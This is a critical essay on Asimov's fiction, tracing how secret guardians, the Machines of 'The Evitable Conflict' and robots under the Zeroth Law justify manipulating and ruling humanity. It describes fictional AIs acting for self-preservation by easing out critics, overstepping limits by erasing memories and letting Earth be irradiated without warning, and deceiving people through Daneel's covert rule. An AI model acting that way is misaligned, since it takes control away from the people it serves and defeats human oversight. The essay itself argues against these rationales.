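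The First Speaker says that Arkady will never know that she was altered, and "will be all the better for it", because the process made her precocious and intelligent. This paternalistic defence is poor because the Second Foundation altered her as a baby for its own purposes, not to give her a better life. It wanted someone to deliver a false answer to her father fifteen years later, and a clever, adventurous girl suited that plan.

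The Second Foundation treated one of its own agents differently. Bail Channis agreed to have a false belief planted in his mind so he could mislead the Mule. He knew he might suffer permanent damage, and afterwards his colleagues restored his original mind from a recording. Arkady never consented, and nobody could restore her in the same way because she had no earlier personality to return to.

Before the test, Darell asks himself, "How can a man know he is not a puppet?" He takes the normal result as proof that he isn't one, but the result would have looked the same if he were. If a controller can shape people from birth without leaving a trace, neither a clean test nor a sincere feeling of freedom can show that they are free. The controller can't use their contentment as evidence of consent either.

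### The Speakers as politicians

*Foundation's Edge* (1982) takes place about 120 years later, when the deception is beginning to fail. Golan Trevize, a councilman on Terminus who will later reject Second Foundation rule for the galaxy, suspects that the Second Foundation still exists. The mayor, Harla Branno, privately agrees but has him arrested for treason when he raises the subject in the Council. The First Speaker had also predicted that Mind Static would be almost forgotten within a century, because there was nobody left to use it against. But near the end of the novel, Branno arrives in a warship whose shield can hold off a Speaker's mind.

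On Trantor, the Speakers now behave much like other politicians. Stor Gendibal, a young and arrogant member of the council, tells the First Speaker, Quindor Shandess, that the Plan is going too well. After a disturbance like the Mule, history should keep drifting off course, and the Second Foundation's own corrections cannot explain why it has stopped. Gendibal concludes that somebody more powerful must also be correcting it. Shandess takes him seriously, but the other Speakers are hostile. Delora Delarmi, who wants to be First Speaker, leads an attempt to impeach Gendibal and drive him out.

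Gendibal saves himself with the help of Sura Novi, one of the Hamish, the farmers who live around the Second Foundation on Trantor. The Speakers depend on the Hamish for food and menial work and think of them as crude and simple. Gendibal shows the council that somebody has made a tiny change in Novi's mind, too delicate for any of them to have managed. This convinces them that he is right. Their contempt for the Hamish keeps them from suspecting that Novi is herself an agent of the people they are looking for.

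Shandess names the unknown group the "Anti-Mules" because they seem to have the Mule's powers but use them to preserve the Plan. The Speakers are alarmed, although the Plan is doing better than ever. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* points out that the Speakers dislike the thought of building a united galaxy for another group to take over, but never ask how they must look to outsiders. For almost five hundred years, they have been planning to take over the galaxy that the First Foundation unites.

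The same essay argues that the Speakers could never be sympathetic rulers, since their organisation is designed to make them different from everyone else in character, values and powers. The 1953 book gives some support for this. The Second Foundation's students grow up without direct contact with the galaxy, and the narrator, following the First Speaker's thoughts, describes his task as managing "stubborn and stupid human beings". In the later novel, the Speakers also judge each other poorly. They can remove a colleague, which is a real check on power, but they nearly remove the one member who has noticed what is going on.

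Gendibal eventually meets his controllers, who belong to the shared mind of Gaia. They adjust his memory and send him home believing he has won a small victory. Darell was also deceived when he tested his daughter and was satisfied with the result.

### The comparison with Plato's noble lie

Goldberg (2019), in *Political Myths in Plato and Asimov*, compares the Second Foundation with the rulers in Plato's *Republic*. Plato's Guardians govern because they alone understand the perfect, unchanging Forms behind ordinary things. To keep each class content with its position, they teach everyone that rulers have gold in their souls, soldiers silver, and workers iron or bronze. Plato calls this story a noble falsehood, or a noble lie in some translations. The Speakers likewise govern because they alone can read the Plan. The Prime Radiant, in whose light nobody casts a shadow, also has a counterpart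 in Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows.

Goldberg finds no evidence that Asimov had Plato in mind. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who also noticed the resemblance and thought the Second Empire "probably wouldn't be very likeable".

Goldberg compares Plato's myth with two of Asimov's: Seldon's claim that he founded Terminus to write an encyclopedia, and the Second Foundation's fake destruction. He judges them by utilitarianism, which he takes to favour whatever produces the most happiness and the least unhappiness, and by Kantianism, which forbids treating people merely as a means to somebody else's end. Plato's myth and the fake destruction get the same result on every point, so the table shows only which side each theory prefers.

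| What Goldberg compares | Utilitarian preference | Kantian preference |
|---|---|---|
| How long the myth controls people | Plato's myth and the fake destruction | The encyclopedia |
| How far ahead it lets rulers predict | The encyclopedia | None |
| How directly it causes the political result | None | The encyclopedia |

In the first row, the encyclopedia lie lasts only fifty years, so many people live to discover it and may be upset. Goldberg thinks a utilitarian would prefer a lie that leaves people in happy ignorance, or that comes out only once they are ready for the truth, while a Kantian would prefer the shorter lie because Seldon eventually tells people what he was doing. Goldberg treats these preferences as cancelling out. The other two rows favour the encyclopedia, so he concludes that it is the most ethical of the three myths.

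This ranking does not determine when a political myth is permissible. In his account, utilitarians approve of all three and Kantians condemn all three. His most general advice is to ask how long any such myth controls people, how much it lets rulers predict, and how directly it brings about the result.

The comparison also makes the fake destruction look rather better than it was. Goldberg counts the fifty agents but not the war on Kalgan. He describes the agents as killed, though the novel leaves open whether they died or went to prison. A lie also isn't obviously better for lasting longer, since the people maintaining it have to keep suppressing doubts, as Branno does with Trevize.

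He is right to prefer the encyclopedia, though, mainly because Seldon set a date for telling the truth. The settlers learned it too late to refuse, but their descendants knew about Seldon's deception and could decide how far to trust him. The Speakers have no date for revealing that they survived, and will do so, if at all, when they judge that people are ready to be ruled by them.

### Thirty thousand years of misery

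*The Foundation Trilogy Reread*, in Amazing Stories, calls the Second Foundation both hero and villain. To trap the Mule, the Second Foundation lured him to a false target, the planet Tazenda, knowing that his fleet would attack. It evacuated the people it could, but millions died. The First Speaker of the time argued that the alternative was much greater destruction across the galaxy over centuries. The review grants that this may well have been true, but still finds the Second Foundation's certainty "sickening".

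The defence is strongest when it compares the Speakers with the rulers people would otherwise have. Without a Second Empire, most of the galaxy would belong to men like Stettin, who took power through his command of the navy and whose subjects know not to question his legitimacy. The Second Foundation interferes with far fewer lives than a warlord does. If Seldon's figures are right, raising the Plan's chance of success by one percentage point shortens the expected period of barbarism by 290 years for quadrillions of people, which makes a few thousand deaths on Kalgan tiny by comparison.

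But almost anything is tiny by comparison, so the Speakers could justify a hundred such wars, or altering every baby on Terminus, if their equations promised a slightly better chance of success. Only they can check the equations, and they will be the ruling class if the Plan succeeds. They have also made terrible mistakes. The First Speaker who defeated the Mule admitted that he had misjudged him, and that "for that fault millions have died on Tazenda". But he was speaking to the Mule and one of his own agents, and nobody from Tazenda could hold him responsible.

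The First Speaker's lesson raises another problem for this defence. He asks whether any Second Empire would fulfil the Plan, and the Student says no. Several could form between 900 and 1,700 years after the Plan began, but only one of them is the right one. Yet all of them would end the dark age, and even the slowest would avoid 28,300 of the 29,000 years of barbarism that Seldon hoped to prevent, or nearly 98 per cent. The misery of the dark age may therefore justify helping some Second Empire to form, but it does little to justify insisting on the one in which psychologists rule.

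The Speakers could answer that the other empires would eventually collapse too, since no earlier culture was very stable. But the first Galactic Empire lasted about twelve thousand years. If the next one lasted half as long, there would be plenty of time to teach mental science openly and let people decide whether they wanted to live under its experts.

### Kingsbury's alternative

Donald Kingsbury's novel *Psychohistorical Crisis* (2001), which uses Asimov's setting without permission and under changed names, takes place after the psychohistorians have won and govern a Second Empire. They keep their mathematics secret because their power depends on being the only people who can predict the future. When the hero, a young psychohistorian named Eron Osa, publishes his research, the authorities punish him by destroying the computer linked to his brain, and he loses much of his memory and skill.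 In the novel, spreading the mathematics is the way to break their monopoly, because others can then make forecasts too.

A reviewer for the Libertarian Futurist Society (2002) finds it plausible to read Kingsbury's book as an ironic reflection of the crisis of Marxism, in which a regime that claimed to apply a science of history proved tyrannical and unstable. The reviewer looks for Kingsbury's alternative in an episode about the archaeology of Earth, which describes how units of measurement spread. The episode contrasts well with psychohistory as Seldon practised it, because a unit of length becomes more useful as more people adopt it, while Seldon's forecasts stop working when too many people learn them.

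Spreading the mathematics need not make all prediction impossible. Suppose, in an example that is not Kingsbury's, that 60 per cent of a province will join a revolt if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing one frightens the government into making concessions, and the higher the forecast, the more it concedes. If the forecast share is *p*, the share that revolts is 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 60 per cent then turns out wrong, because only 30 per cent revolt, but a forecast of 40 per cent comes true, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

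A public version of the Plan could use only forecasts of this second kind, which still hold when everyone has read them. It could lead people only to futures they would still help bring about after learning of them. By the First Speaker's account, rule by psychologists is not one of those futures, because people who saw it coming would fight it.

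## The Zeroth Law: from preventing harm to a licence to rule

The Speakers hide because people who knew about them would fight them. In *I, Robot*, published the year he thought he had finished writing about the Speakers, Asimov (1950) gave another set of controllers a gentler reason for secrecy. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story of the collection, the robot expert Susan Calvin suspects that the computers running the world economy have taken charge of humanity's whole future. She thinks they won't admit it because the news would make people unhappy.

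### The Machines and their critics

The story, which Deseret News (2026) places in 2052, divides Earth into four Regions, each with its own Machine. The Machines take in economic data and tell managers what to build, grow and ship. War and hunger have disappeared. Then small things go wrong. A canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, a steel company produces too much, and a food plant in China lays off a few thousand workers. Waste in the Eastern Region rises from about a thousandth of one per cent of output to nearly a tenth.

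Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, finds that several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent being "the Machine's office-boy". He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. He wants to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make new executives sign an oath that they don't belong to it. He concedes that this would sacrifice some civil liberties.

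Calvin tells him that disobeying a Machine is harder than he thinks, because it uses every departure from its instructions as data for its next calculation. To take an example that is not in the story, if a manager always orders ten per cent less steel than the Machine recommends, the Machine can recommend about eleven per cent more than is needed, and the manager will order the right amount. If results are still poor, the Machines must have intended them to be.

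In Calvin's version of the First Law, the Machines protect humanity instead of individual human beings. She reasons that economic disruption harms humanity most, and that losing the Machines would disrupt the economy most. So the Machines must protect themselves first, and they do it by easing their opponents out of positions of influence. Rama Vrasayana's iodine plant goes bankrupt because the Machine lets a more efficient competitor open in the same city without warning him. He takes a lesser job at the new plant. Francisco Villafranca, an engineer, leaves the Mexican Canal after a cave-in. When officials rerun his figures, the Machine gives an answer that would have prevented the accident, and nobody believes his protest that it gave him a different answer the first time.

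If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction remarks that the Machines technically break the First Law, though only for very small values of "harm". That description fits the case of Vrasayana, who loses some pay and status, but it understates the harm done by a Machine that brought down a canal cutting to end one man's career. The collapse could have killed somebody, though the official who tells Byerley about it thinks nobody died.

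The Third Law puts a robot's own survival last, but Calvin's reasoning puts the Machines' survival first for humanity's sake, much as the Speakers came to treat their own secrecy as a public good. Her theory is nearly impossible to refute. Because she and Byerley both assume that the Machines cannot make mistakes, even economic trouble counts as evidence that they are pursuing some other aim. Byerley objects that she doesn't know any of this, and she agrees that it is a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. When someone asked a Machine about the errors, it replied only that the matter "admits of no explanation", which she takes to mean that an explanation would do harm.

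Byerley's ban would have been illiberal but public, so the Society's members would have known what was happening to them and a later Congress could have repealed it. Nobody can repeal what the Machines are doing. Calvin answers that humanity never had any say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war. But the Machines, unlike the climate, single out the people who object to them.

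Calvin admits that she has no idea where the Machines are heading. She says people might be happiest in a farming society with a smaller population, in huge cities, under a rigid caste system, or with no government at all, and that only the Machines know. Byerley calls this horrible, and she replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" Earlier in the story, though, another official tells Byerley that the Machines cannot grade cotton. Experienced buyers do it by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, and they can't explain their judgement well enough for anyone to turn it into data. Calvin never explains how, given this limit, the Machines could judge which kind of society is best.

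### From a deathbed to a law

Calvin is a human interpreting computers, but in *Robots and Empire* (1985) two robots, Daneel and his friend Giskard, work out a similar rule for themselves and intend to act on it. The long-lived Spacers, whose ancestors colonised the nearer planets with the help of robots, are losing ground to the Settlers, newer colonists from Earth who refuse to use robots. Some Spacers want to destroy Earth. Daneel and Giskard, who has mentalic powers, realise that an attack is coming.

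Daneel begins from his memory of what his old partner, the detective Elijah Baley, told him while dying more than a century and a half earlier. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* reproduces the speech. Baley said that no single death is important, because each person's work joins a whole that lasts as long as humanity does. He compared this whole to a tapestry of lives "past and present and to come", in which one life is only a thread. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), which analyses the stories as if they were engineering proposals, quotes his final instruction to think about the tapestry and "not let the trailing off of a single thread affect you".

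Baley was comforting a robot who had to watch a human being die and could not prevent it. The thread he spoke of was his own life, which was ending naturally. He did not suggest in the speech that anyone may end a life to benefit humanity as a whole.

The next step comes on Solaria, where Daneel and Giskard meet robots that attack visitors. The makers of these robots have taught them that only people with a Solarian accent are human, so the First Law does not protect anyone else. Daneel and Giskard see that the Laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". They decide to count every member of the species as human. But Daneel also wonders whether robots could change the Laws, if people can. He gets as far as the syllable "mod" before his brain begins to seize up, and Giskard tells him to go no further.

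Meanwhile, the danger to Earth is growing. One of the robots senses a coming catastrophe but complains, "I can only follow the Laws." Daneel finally states the new law during a confrontation with Vasilia, a human roboticist who wants to take Giskard from his owner, Gladia. "Humanity as a whole is more important than a single human being," he argues, so a law protecting humanity must rank above the law protecting each human being.

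Even someone who accepts the premise can reject the conclusion. Most people would agree that a city matters more than one of its residents, but would not let a bus driver decide which resident to sacrifice. Daneel also needs the premise that robots are competent to judge what harms humanity and entitled to act on their judgement. Only the robots assess that competence, and Clarke notes that they judge themselves more capable than anyone else of handling these problems.

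The law's effect also depends on what Daneel means by humanity. Clarke points out that the word can refer to all individual people taken together, or to something distinct from them, as when people speak of "the State". If Daneel means the first, he hardly needs a new law, because Asimov had already let robots in other stories harm one person to save several. The reason given in one of them is that it would be impractical to expect robots to weigh people's talent or usefulness, so "we go by numbers." The Zeroth Law adds most when humanity means the tapestry, which includes the dead and the unborn. But then a robot could decide that something is good for humanity even though it is bad for everyone alive.

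### Can anyone point to humanity?

Vasilia objects at once that humanity is an abstraction. She argues that a robot can see and understand an injury to a particular person, but nobody can point to humanity or see it injured. Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, attributes this objection to Giskard. Clarke, who quotes the dialogue, attributes it to a human roboticist who has just heard Daneel announce the law, which makes Vasilia the more likely speaker. Giskard raises a related worry when he tells Daneel that the First Law deals with definite individuals and certainties, whereas "Your Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities."

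Clarke replies to Giskard that the First Law involves probabilities too. A robot that knocks a child out of the path of a tractor is judging that the bruises will probably be less serious than the collision. But he agrees with Giskard's main point, because harm to a whole population is much harder to estimate than harm to one child.

Daneel answers Vasilia later. He says that on approaching Earth, it is possible to "detect the hum of the mental activity" of the entire population. He reasons that the galaxy must have a hum too, so humanity is something a robot can point to after all. Of the two robots, only Giskard could hear such a hum, and Daneel seems to offer the idea partly to help his friend believe in the law.

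Clarke suspects sophistry here, and the argument does miss half of Vasilia's point. The roar of a stadium proves that there is a crowd inside, but it doesn't show whether the crowd is better off than it would have been at home. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and nobody can hear the hum of a history that did not take place. A robot with mentalics could also make the hum more pleasant by adjusting people until they were content.

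### The ranking with its exceptions

When Daneel puts a new law at the top, he has to amend the other three. Clarke sets out the result, which in slightly shortened form is:

0. A robot may not "injure humanity", nor may it, "through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm".
1. It may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction, "unless this would violate the Zeroth Law of Robotics".
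2. It must obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the Zeroth or First Law".
3. It must protect its own existence, provided that this "does not conflict with the Zeroth, First, or Second Law".

Each of these seemingly technical exceptions takes something away from people. A robot may now withdraw the First Law's protection from anyone whose safety seems to conflict with humanity's. Under the original Second Law, a person could order a robot to stop what it was doing, or even to dismantle itself, unless somebody would be harmed. A robot that thinks humanity depends on it can now refuse. The Third Law still comes last, but this hardly limits such a robot, because it can defend itself under the highest law instead, as Calvin's Machines do.

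The new law also has a different origin from the others. Manufacturers built the Three Laws into robots' brains, and the public accepted robots on that understanding. Daneel reasoned his way to the Zeroth Law without anyone's agreement, and only he and Giskard know that robots now operate under it. So a person governed by a Zeroth Law robot cannot know that its promise never to hurt anyone now has an exception.

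### Who decides what

Summaries of the novel often run the two robots together, or credit Daneel with everything because he survives. The main decisions are these:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Formulating the Zeroth Law | Daneel |
| Objecting that humanity is an abstraction | Vasilia |
| Erasing Vasilia's knowledge of Giskard's powers | Giskard |
| Disabling Amadiro, who wants to kill Earth's people | Giskard |
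| Switching on the device that makes Earth radioactive | Mandamus |
| Letting Mandamus do it | Giskard |

Giskard was managing people long before he had the Zeroth Law as a general principle to justify it. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, he came to believe that Earth's people should settle the galaxy, and he used his powers to encourage them to leave. He also reprogrammed some of Earth's robots to influence its officials.

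When Vasilia works out that Giskard can read and alter minds, he makes her forget it. In Clarke's account of the reasoning, people would be alarmed to learn of a mind-reading robot, and the robot may therefore remove the knowledge "so that they could not be harmed by it". By this argument, a robot can hide its own power by erasing people's memories and treat this as protecting them.

The climax takes place on Earth, at the former site of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Two Spacers, Kelden Amadiro and Levular Mandamus, have brought a device that increases the radioactivity of uranium, and they are arguing about how to use it. When Amadiro admits that he means to kill Earth's people, Giskard stops him by interfering with his brain, which damages it irreversibly, according to Wikipedia's *Robots and Empire*.

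Mandamus has a different aim. In the summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, he says he approves of people spreading across the galaxy, and that the disaster will force those still on Earth to leave. It will also end Earth's almost religious importance to the Settlers, which keeps them from going further. He chooses a setting that will take 150 years. The robots came to stop him, but according to Fandom, Giskard lets him go ahead because Giskard judges that a slow death for the planet is best for humanity. EBSCO's summary includes Mandamus's success but not Giskard's decision to allow it.

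The best defence of the decision is that the radiation would increase slowly. Over 150 years, people would have time to leave, and nobody need die of radiation in the first days. But Giskard had just shown that he could stop a man by altering his mind, so he could have stopped Mandamus too. The Settlers already outnumbered the Spacers and were founding new worlds without anyone poisoning Earth. If emigration had later slowed, the robots could have reconsidered. Giskard gave up that chance when he let the device run without asking Earth's inhabitants or even warning them, and in *Foundation and Earth* the planet is dead.

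Asimov may not have thought these alternatives were open to him. He had already made Earth radioactive in *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), an early Empire novel, and now had to supply a cause. He chose to make a well-meaning robot responsible.

### Why the choice destroys Giskard

Giskard does not survive his decision for long. According to TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire*, he cannot be sure whether he has done harm or good, and his brain shuts down. Such doubt can be fatal because the Laws are part of the physical structure of a robot's brain, and a conflict between them puts the brain under strain.

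In "Runaround", a robot has a weak order to approach a dangerous place and an unusually strong instinct to protect itself, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. In the later novels, people call this kind of paralysis roblock. Advanced robots can usually avoid it by picking one of two equally bad options at random and sticking to it. Giskard is advanced enough to choose, so his trouble comes after he has chosen.

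By standing aside, he has allowed harm to come to everyone on Earth, which the First Law forbids as firmly as injuring them himself. His only excuse is the exception for the Zeroth Law, which covers him if the poisoning benefits humanity. He believes that it will, but it would take thousands of years to find out, while the harm to Earth is plain to him now. If he is wrong about the benefit, he has broken the Zeroth Law as well.

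The measurement objection therefore has practical consequences. Vasilia asked whether a robot could see an injury to humanity, and Giskard dies because he can't. Asimov's robots suffer severely for causing harm that they cannot justify, so his death could be read as a safeguard, but it is a poor one for Earth because it takes effect only after the device is running.

It may even make the next decision worse. Before he shuts down, Giskard passes his mental powers to Daneel, so the robot who invented the law now has the power to apply it, without the one who doubted it. This is a single case, but any system that destroys doubters and leaves confident people in charge will tend to produce the same result.

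### The ban and the duty

The Zeroth Law contains two rules that make very different demands. One forbids a robot to harm humanity, and the other forbids it to let humanity come to harm through inaction.

A robot can always obey the ban by doing nothing. If someone ordered it to help build a weapon that could wipe out the species, it would only have to refuse. The ban could also stop it from rescuing one person by a method that endangered everyone, but would never give it a reason to hurt anybody.

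A robot can break the Zeroth Law by doing nothing. It has to look for threats to humanity and deal with them, and this work never ends because humanity is never completely safe. The law also sets no minimum size for the harm. A bad harvest, an unwise election or a falling birth rate might each leave humanity slightly worse off, so each would fall within the robot's duty. A robot can also carry out this duty for thousands of years, whereas a human official with the same mandate would eventually retire.

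According to Inaba, the robots eventually recognise that their help harms people by making them weak and dependent, so they withdraw from human society. Yet they cannot accept the risk that people will then decline or die out. Daneel therefore keeps watching in secret and intervenes when he thinks it necessary, as he will throughout the history of the Empire. Because the robots still have a duty to prevent harm, they may reverse their policy of leaving people alone at any time.

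Removing the duty to prevent harm would be the obvious fix, and Asimov had tried something like it in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Workers at a research base had to expose themselves briefly to radiation, and the robots kept dragging them out. The base therefore obtained some robots whose First Law, as a passage quoted by Shmoop explains, only banned harming people. Calvin saw that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above somebody, knowing that it was fast enough to catch it. Letting go would not count as harm, because the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, the robot would be free to let it hit the person.

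A ban on harming humanity would have the same weakness. A robot could start a dangerous process that it knew how to stop, and then decline to stop it. To prevent this, the ban would also have to cover the consequences of whatever the robot has set in motion. That would make it broader, but still much narrower than a duty to protect humanity from everything.

### One chance in a million

How little evidence a robot needs under this duty becomes clear from an invented case. Suppose there are 8 billion people, and a robot believes that killing one of them would lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Multiplying the number of people by the change in risk gives the expected number of lives saved:

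8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

On these figures, killing one person to save an expected 8,000 looks justified, and the inaction clause does not even allow the robot to refuse. The estimated reduction in risk could be far smaller, since a reduction of one in 8 billion would still save one expected life, equal to the one taken.

If the robot overestimates the reduction in risk by one in a million, it murders someone without reducing the risk at all. If it overestimates by two in a million, the killing raises the risk by one in a million and causes 8,001 expected deaths, including the victim's.

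Nobody could discover an error of this size. If the risk of extinction is about one per cent, an observer would need to compare roughly 80 billion Earths on which the robot killed someone with 80 billion on which it did not to detect a difference of one in a million with reasonable confidence. There is only one Earth, and an observer could not infer from humanity's survival whether the killing had helped.

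Errors also don't cancel out, because a robot acts only on the estimates that favour acting. A robot might consider a thousand killings, none of which would change the risk. Even if it is honest and unbiased, and overestimates the benefit of a killing as often as it underestimates it, about five hundred of the killings will seem to help, and it will feel obliged to commit them.

Baley's tapestry makes matters worse because it includes people who have not been born. If the robot counts 8 trillion future lives, cutting the risk of losing them by one in a million saves an expected 8 million. As the robot counts more lives, a smaller change in risk is enough to justify a killing, and the figure becomes harder for anyone to check.

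People accept small risks to individuals to protect many others. A vaccine regulator may approve a vaccine that kills one recipient in a million because it prevents many more deaths. But the regulator can count deaths among millions of recipients, publish the figures and withdraw the vaccine if too many people die. Giskard had only one planet to judge by and could not undo the radiation if he turned out to be wrong.

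### Brin's objection

In the panel discussion by Bear and colleagues, David Brin argues that the Zeroth Law lets robots do whatever they can "rationalize as being in humanity's long-term best interest". He thinks the Three Laws fail in the same way once robots are "smart enough to be lawyers", and he treats the Zeroth Law as proof. Daneel and Giskard started with a strict prohibition on hurting people and reasoned their way to a law that permits it.

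Asimov had made nearly the same joke in *The Caves of Steel*, where Baley sourly restates the First Law so that a robot must not hurt anyone "unless he can think of a way to prove" that it is for the person's ultimate good. In a novel published thirty years later, Daneel builds the Zeroth Law on the dying words of Baley, who had seen the danger of such reasoning.

"Whatever they can rationalise" goes a little too far, because Giskard had to believe his justification and died of doubt when he couldn't believe it enough. But the objection applies to honest robots too. Calvin lists a caste system and the abolition of government among the futures that might be best for humanity. If a sincere expert cannot name a kind of society that the law would rule out, the law would do very little to restrain a sincere robot.

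Brin planned to have a group of robots raise this objection in his own Foundation novel. They reject the Zeroth Law and believe that people should be obeyed and told the truth about their past. They call themselves Calvinians and revere Susan Calvin, who spent her career defending the Three Laws they follow. She is an odd choice because, at the end of that career, she was the first to rewrite the First Law for humanity's benefit and was delighted by the result, which the Calvinians overlook.

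### The case for a higher law

A defender of the Zeroth Law can answer that robots without it would be worse in an emergency. As Clarke notes, a robot that follows the First Law strictly has to protect a person even when the survival of humanity is at stake. Suppose someone is about to release a deadly virus, and a robot can prevent it only by breaking the person's arm. The ban on injury forbids this, while the inaction clause requires the robot to save everyone else. In the later novels, Asimov's robots generally treat harm they do as worse than harm they allow, so this robot would at best hesitate and at worst let the virus out.

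This is a good argument for some exception to the First Law, but the exception can be much narrower than Daneel's. Ordinary law lets a bystander use force to stop an attacker when the danger is immediate and nothing gentler will work, and a court can examine the case afterwards. A robot with the same permission could break the arm without having to judge humanity's long-term good, and it would have to account for what it did.

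The narrow exception would also have allowed Giskard to stop Amadiro. Giskard caught him with the device in front of him, heard him admit what he intended, and could have justified his own actions in any court on Earth. But Giskard needed the broad law to stand by while Mandamus poisoned the planet for its inhabitants' descendants, because the narrow exception would not have allowed it.

Slow disasters with no attacker to stop are the harder cases for the narrow exception. People on Earth might have stagnated if they had stayed, for example. But a robot that foresees such a danger can warn people, at the risk that they ignore or reject a warning that turns out to be right. Asimov's robots avoid that risk by never warning anyone.

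The robots draw a different lesson from how hard the law is to apply. To know what will harm humanity, they would need reliable laws of human behaviour, which the novel calls the Laws of Humanics and which "may not even exist". Giskard begins work on such a science, which will become psychohistory. But the robots want to make sure that people do the right thing, not only predict what they will do. Clarke quotes their conclusion that it is not sufficient to choose between groups of human beings: "we must be able to shape." When Giskard shuts down, no human knows that the robots have reached this conclusion, or that Daneel now has the mentalic powers to act on it.

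## Daneel's secret rule over the Empire

When *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) opens, Daneel has been acting on that conclusion for nearly twenty thousand years. He now calls himself Eto Demerzel and serves as First Minister to Emperor Cleon I, who does not know that a robot runs his government. In this novel and its sequel, *Forward the Foundation* (1993), Daneel applies the Zeroth Law to the daily work of governing, much of which is play-acting.

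### The minister and the journalist

Hari Seldon, then a young mathematician visiting Trantor, gives a paper arguing that psychohistory is possible in theory, though he doubts anyone could ever use it. Cleon wants forecasts to steady his throne, but Seldon tells him there are none. Soon afterwards a journalist named Chetter Hummin warns Seldon that Demerzel is hunting him. Hummin also says that the Empire is dying and that Seldon must turn psychohistory into a working science. He hides Seldon in one part of Trantor after another and finds him a protector, the historian Dors Venabili.

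Hummin and Demerzel are both Daneel, so Seldon has been fleeing from the same person who keeps rescuing him. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* says that half the dangers in the book are artificial, and describes the chase as a grand tour that Demerzel arranged for a promising academic. The tour does help Seldon's research, because Trantor has eight hundred sectors with very different customs, and he realises that he can study the planet as a small model of the whole Empire. But he might have learned the same thing with a research grant and permission to travel. Seldon later uses the same trick on a larger scale, when he provokes the threat that sends his settlers to Terminus.

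Since Daneel also has mentalic powers, Seldon cannot know how much of his new enthusiasm for psychohistory is his own.

Eight years later, a demagogue named Laskin Joranum tries to bring down Demerzel, the First Minister. Seldon's adopted son, Raych, feeds Joranum the secret that Demerzel is a robot, and Joranum makes it public. Demerzel, coached by Seldon, laughs at the charge. Nobody can imagine a robot laughing, and the ridicule ends Joranum's career.

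Joranum would probably have governed badly, but his accusation was true. It was the closest the Empire's public came to learning who ruled it, and after that laugh anyone who repeated the claim would look like a fool. Demerzel then resigns, Cleon appoints Seldon in his place, and Daneel leaves to attend to the rest of the galaxy. Käkelä observes that when Asimov's characters find that people resent being managed, the usual lesson is that the guardians must stay secret and outside society, and seldom that democracy is needed. Daneel's resignation fits this pattern, since he gives up only the office, which a rival could have taken from him, and keeps his real power.

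### What the law cannot calculate

Daneel puts this much effort into one mathematician because he still needs a way to measure harm to humanity, and the lack of one destroyed Giskard. In *Foundation and Earth* he admits to Golan Trevize, the councilman from Terminus, that in practice the robots could never decide what would injure humanity as a whole.

Suppose a provincial governor is cruel but keeps the peace among forty planets (the example is not Asimov's). Daneel has to decide whether to remove him, and psychohistory is supposed to forecast the next few centuries with or without him.

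A perfect forecast might show Daneel that keeping the governor would give the Empire another two hundred years, but not whether those years would be good for anyone. Someone still has to decide how much cruelty a longer peace is worth, and in practice Daneel does.

Daneel also disturbs the forecasts he wants to use. Psychohistory assumes that humans are the only intelligent beings, so to a psychohistorian he resembles the Mule, though his intentions are better. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* similarly objects that access to robots and mentalics derails Seldon's science, and adds that Asimov never seems to recognise this.

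If Daneel needs psychohistory to know what harms humanity, he has ruled without that knowledge for almost his entire career. In the panel discussion by Bear and colleagues, David Brin argues that the robots must already have had some version of psychohistory, or they could not have designed an Empire that lasted so long. The moderator, Joseph Miller, suggests that they weren't happy with the version they had. Either could be right, but the Empire's long life is weak evidence that Daneel knew how his rule affected humanity, because a society can also last when somebody keeps removing the people who would change it.

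### Dors Venabili

Dors is a robot too, and Daneel has ordered her to keep Seldon alive. The reasoning for this order goes back to *Robots and Empire*. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* describes a scene in which Daneel protects Giskard ahead of Gladia, the human next to him, and justifies it by Giskard's "potential service to humanity". The First Law would have required him to protect Gladia first. Under the Zeroth Law, a robot can rank individuals by their usefulness to the species, and Seldon ranks very high because he is the one person who might produce psychohistory.

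Dors stays with Seldon for twenty-eight years and becomes his wife. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* considers her Asimov's finest attempt at a robot who is more than a logical being, because she has passions, gets angry, laughs and learns to love. Seldon suspects early on what she is and loves her anyway, so it would be unfair to call the marriage a fraud. But Daneel chose her for the post, and she is his agent in the home of the man his plans depend on.

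In *Forward the Foundation*, Tamwile Elar, an ambitious mathematician on Seldon's staff, wants to take over the project. He has helped develop a device that improves the display of the psychohistorical equations, and its field is slowly wrecking Dors's brain. When she confronts him, she kills him with a single blow. She gets back to Seldon but dies in front of him, because the device has damaged her badly and the strain of killing a human being has made the damage worse.

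Dors has a better case for killing Elar than Giskard has for abandoning Earth. Elar was attacking her, he was in front of her, and as her body failed she may have had no gentler way to stop him. Killing him still destroys her. Asimov plainly wants readers to feel that a robot cannot take a life without grave harm to itself, however good the reason.

Giskard and Dors suffered those consequences, but Daneel was in charge. He formulated the Zeroth Law, assigned Dors to Seldon, and outlived both robots. If a robot suffers for harm that it does or directly allows, a robot that gives the orders can avoid most of that suffering by leaving the harm to others. Nothing suggests that Daneel delegates for this reason, but he makes policy while feeling little of the suffering that is supposed to restrain robots.

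### A galaxy that has forgotten Earth

In *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize and the historian Janov Pelorat search for humanity's original planet and find that someone has removed it from the galaxy's records. They eventually learn that Daneel was responsible, and that he did it to keep visitors away from his base on Earth's Moon.

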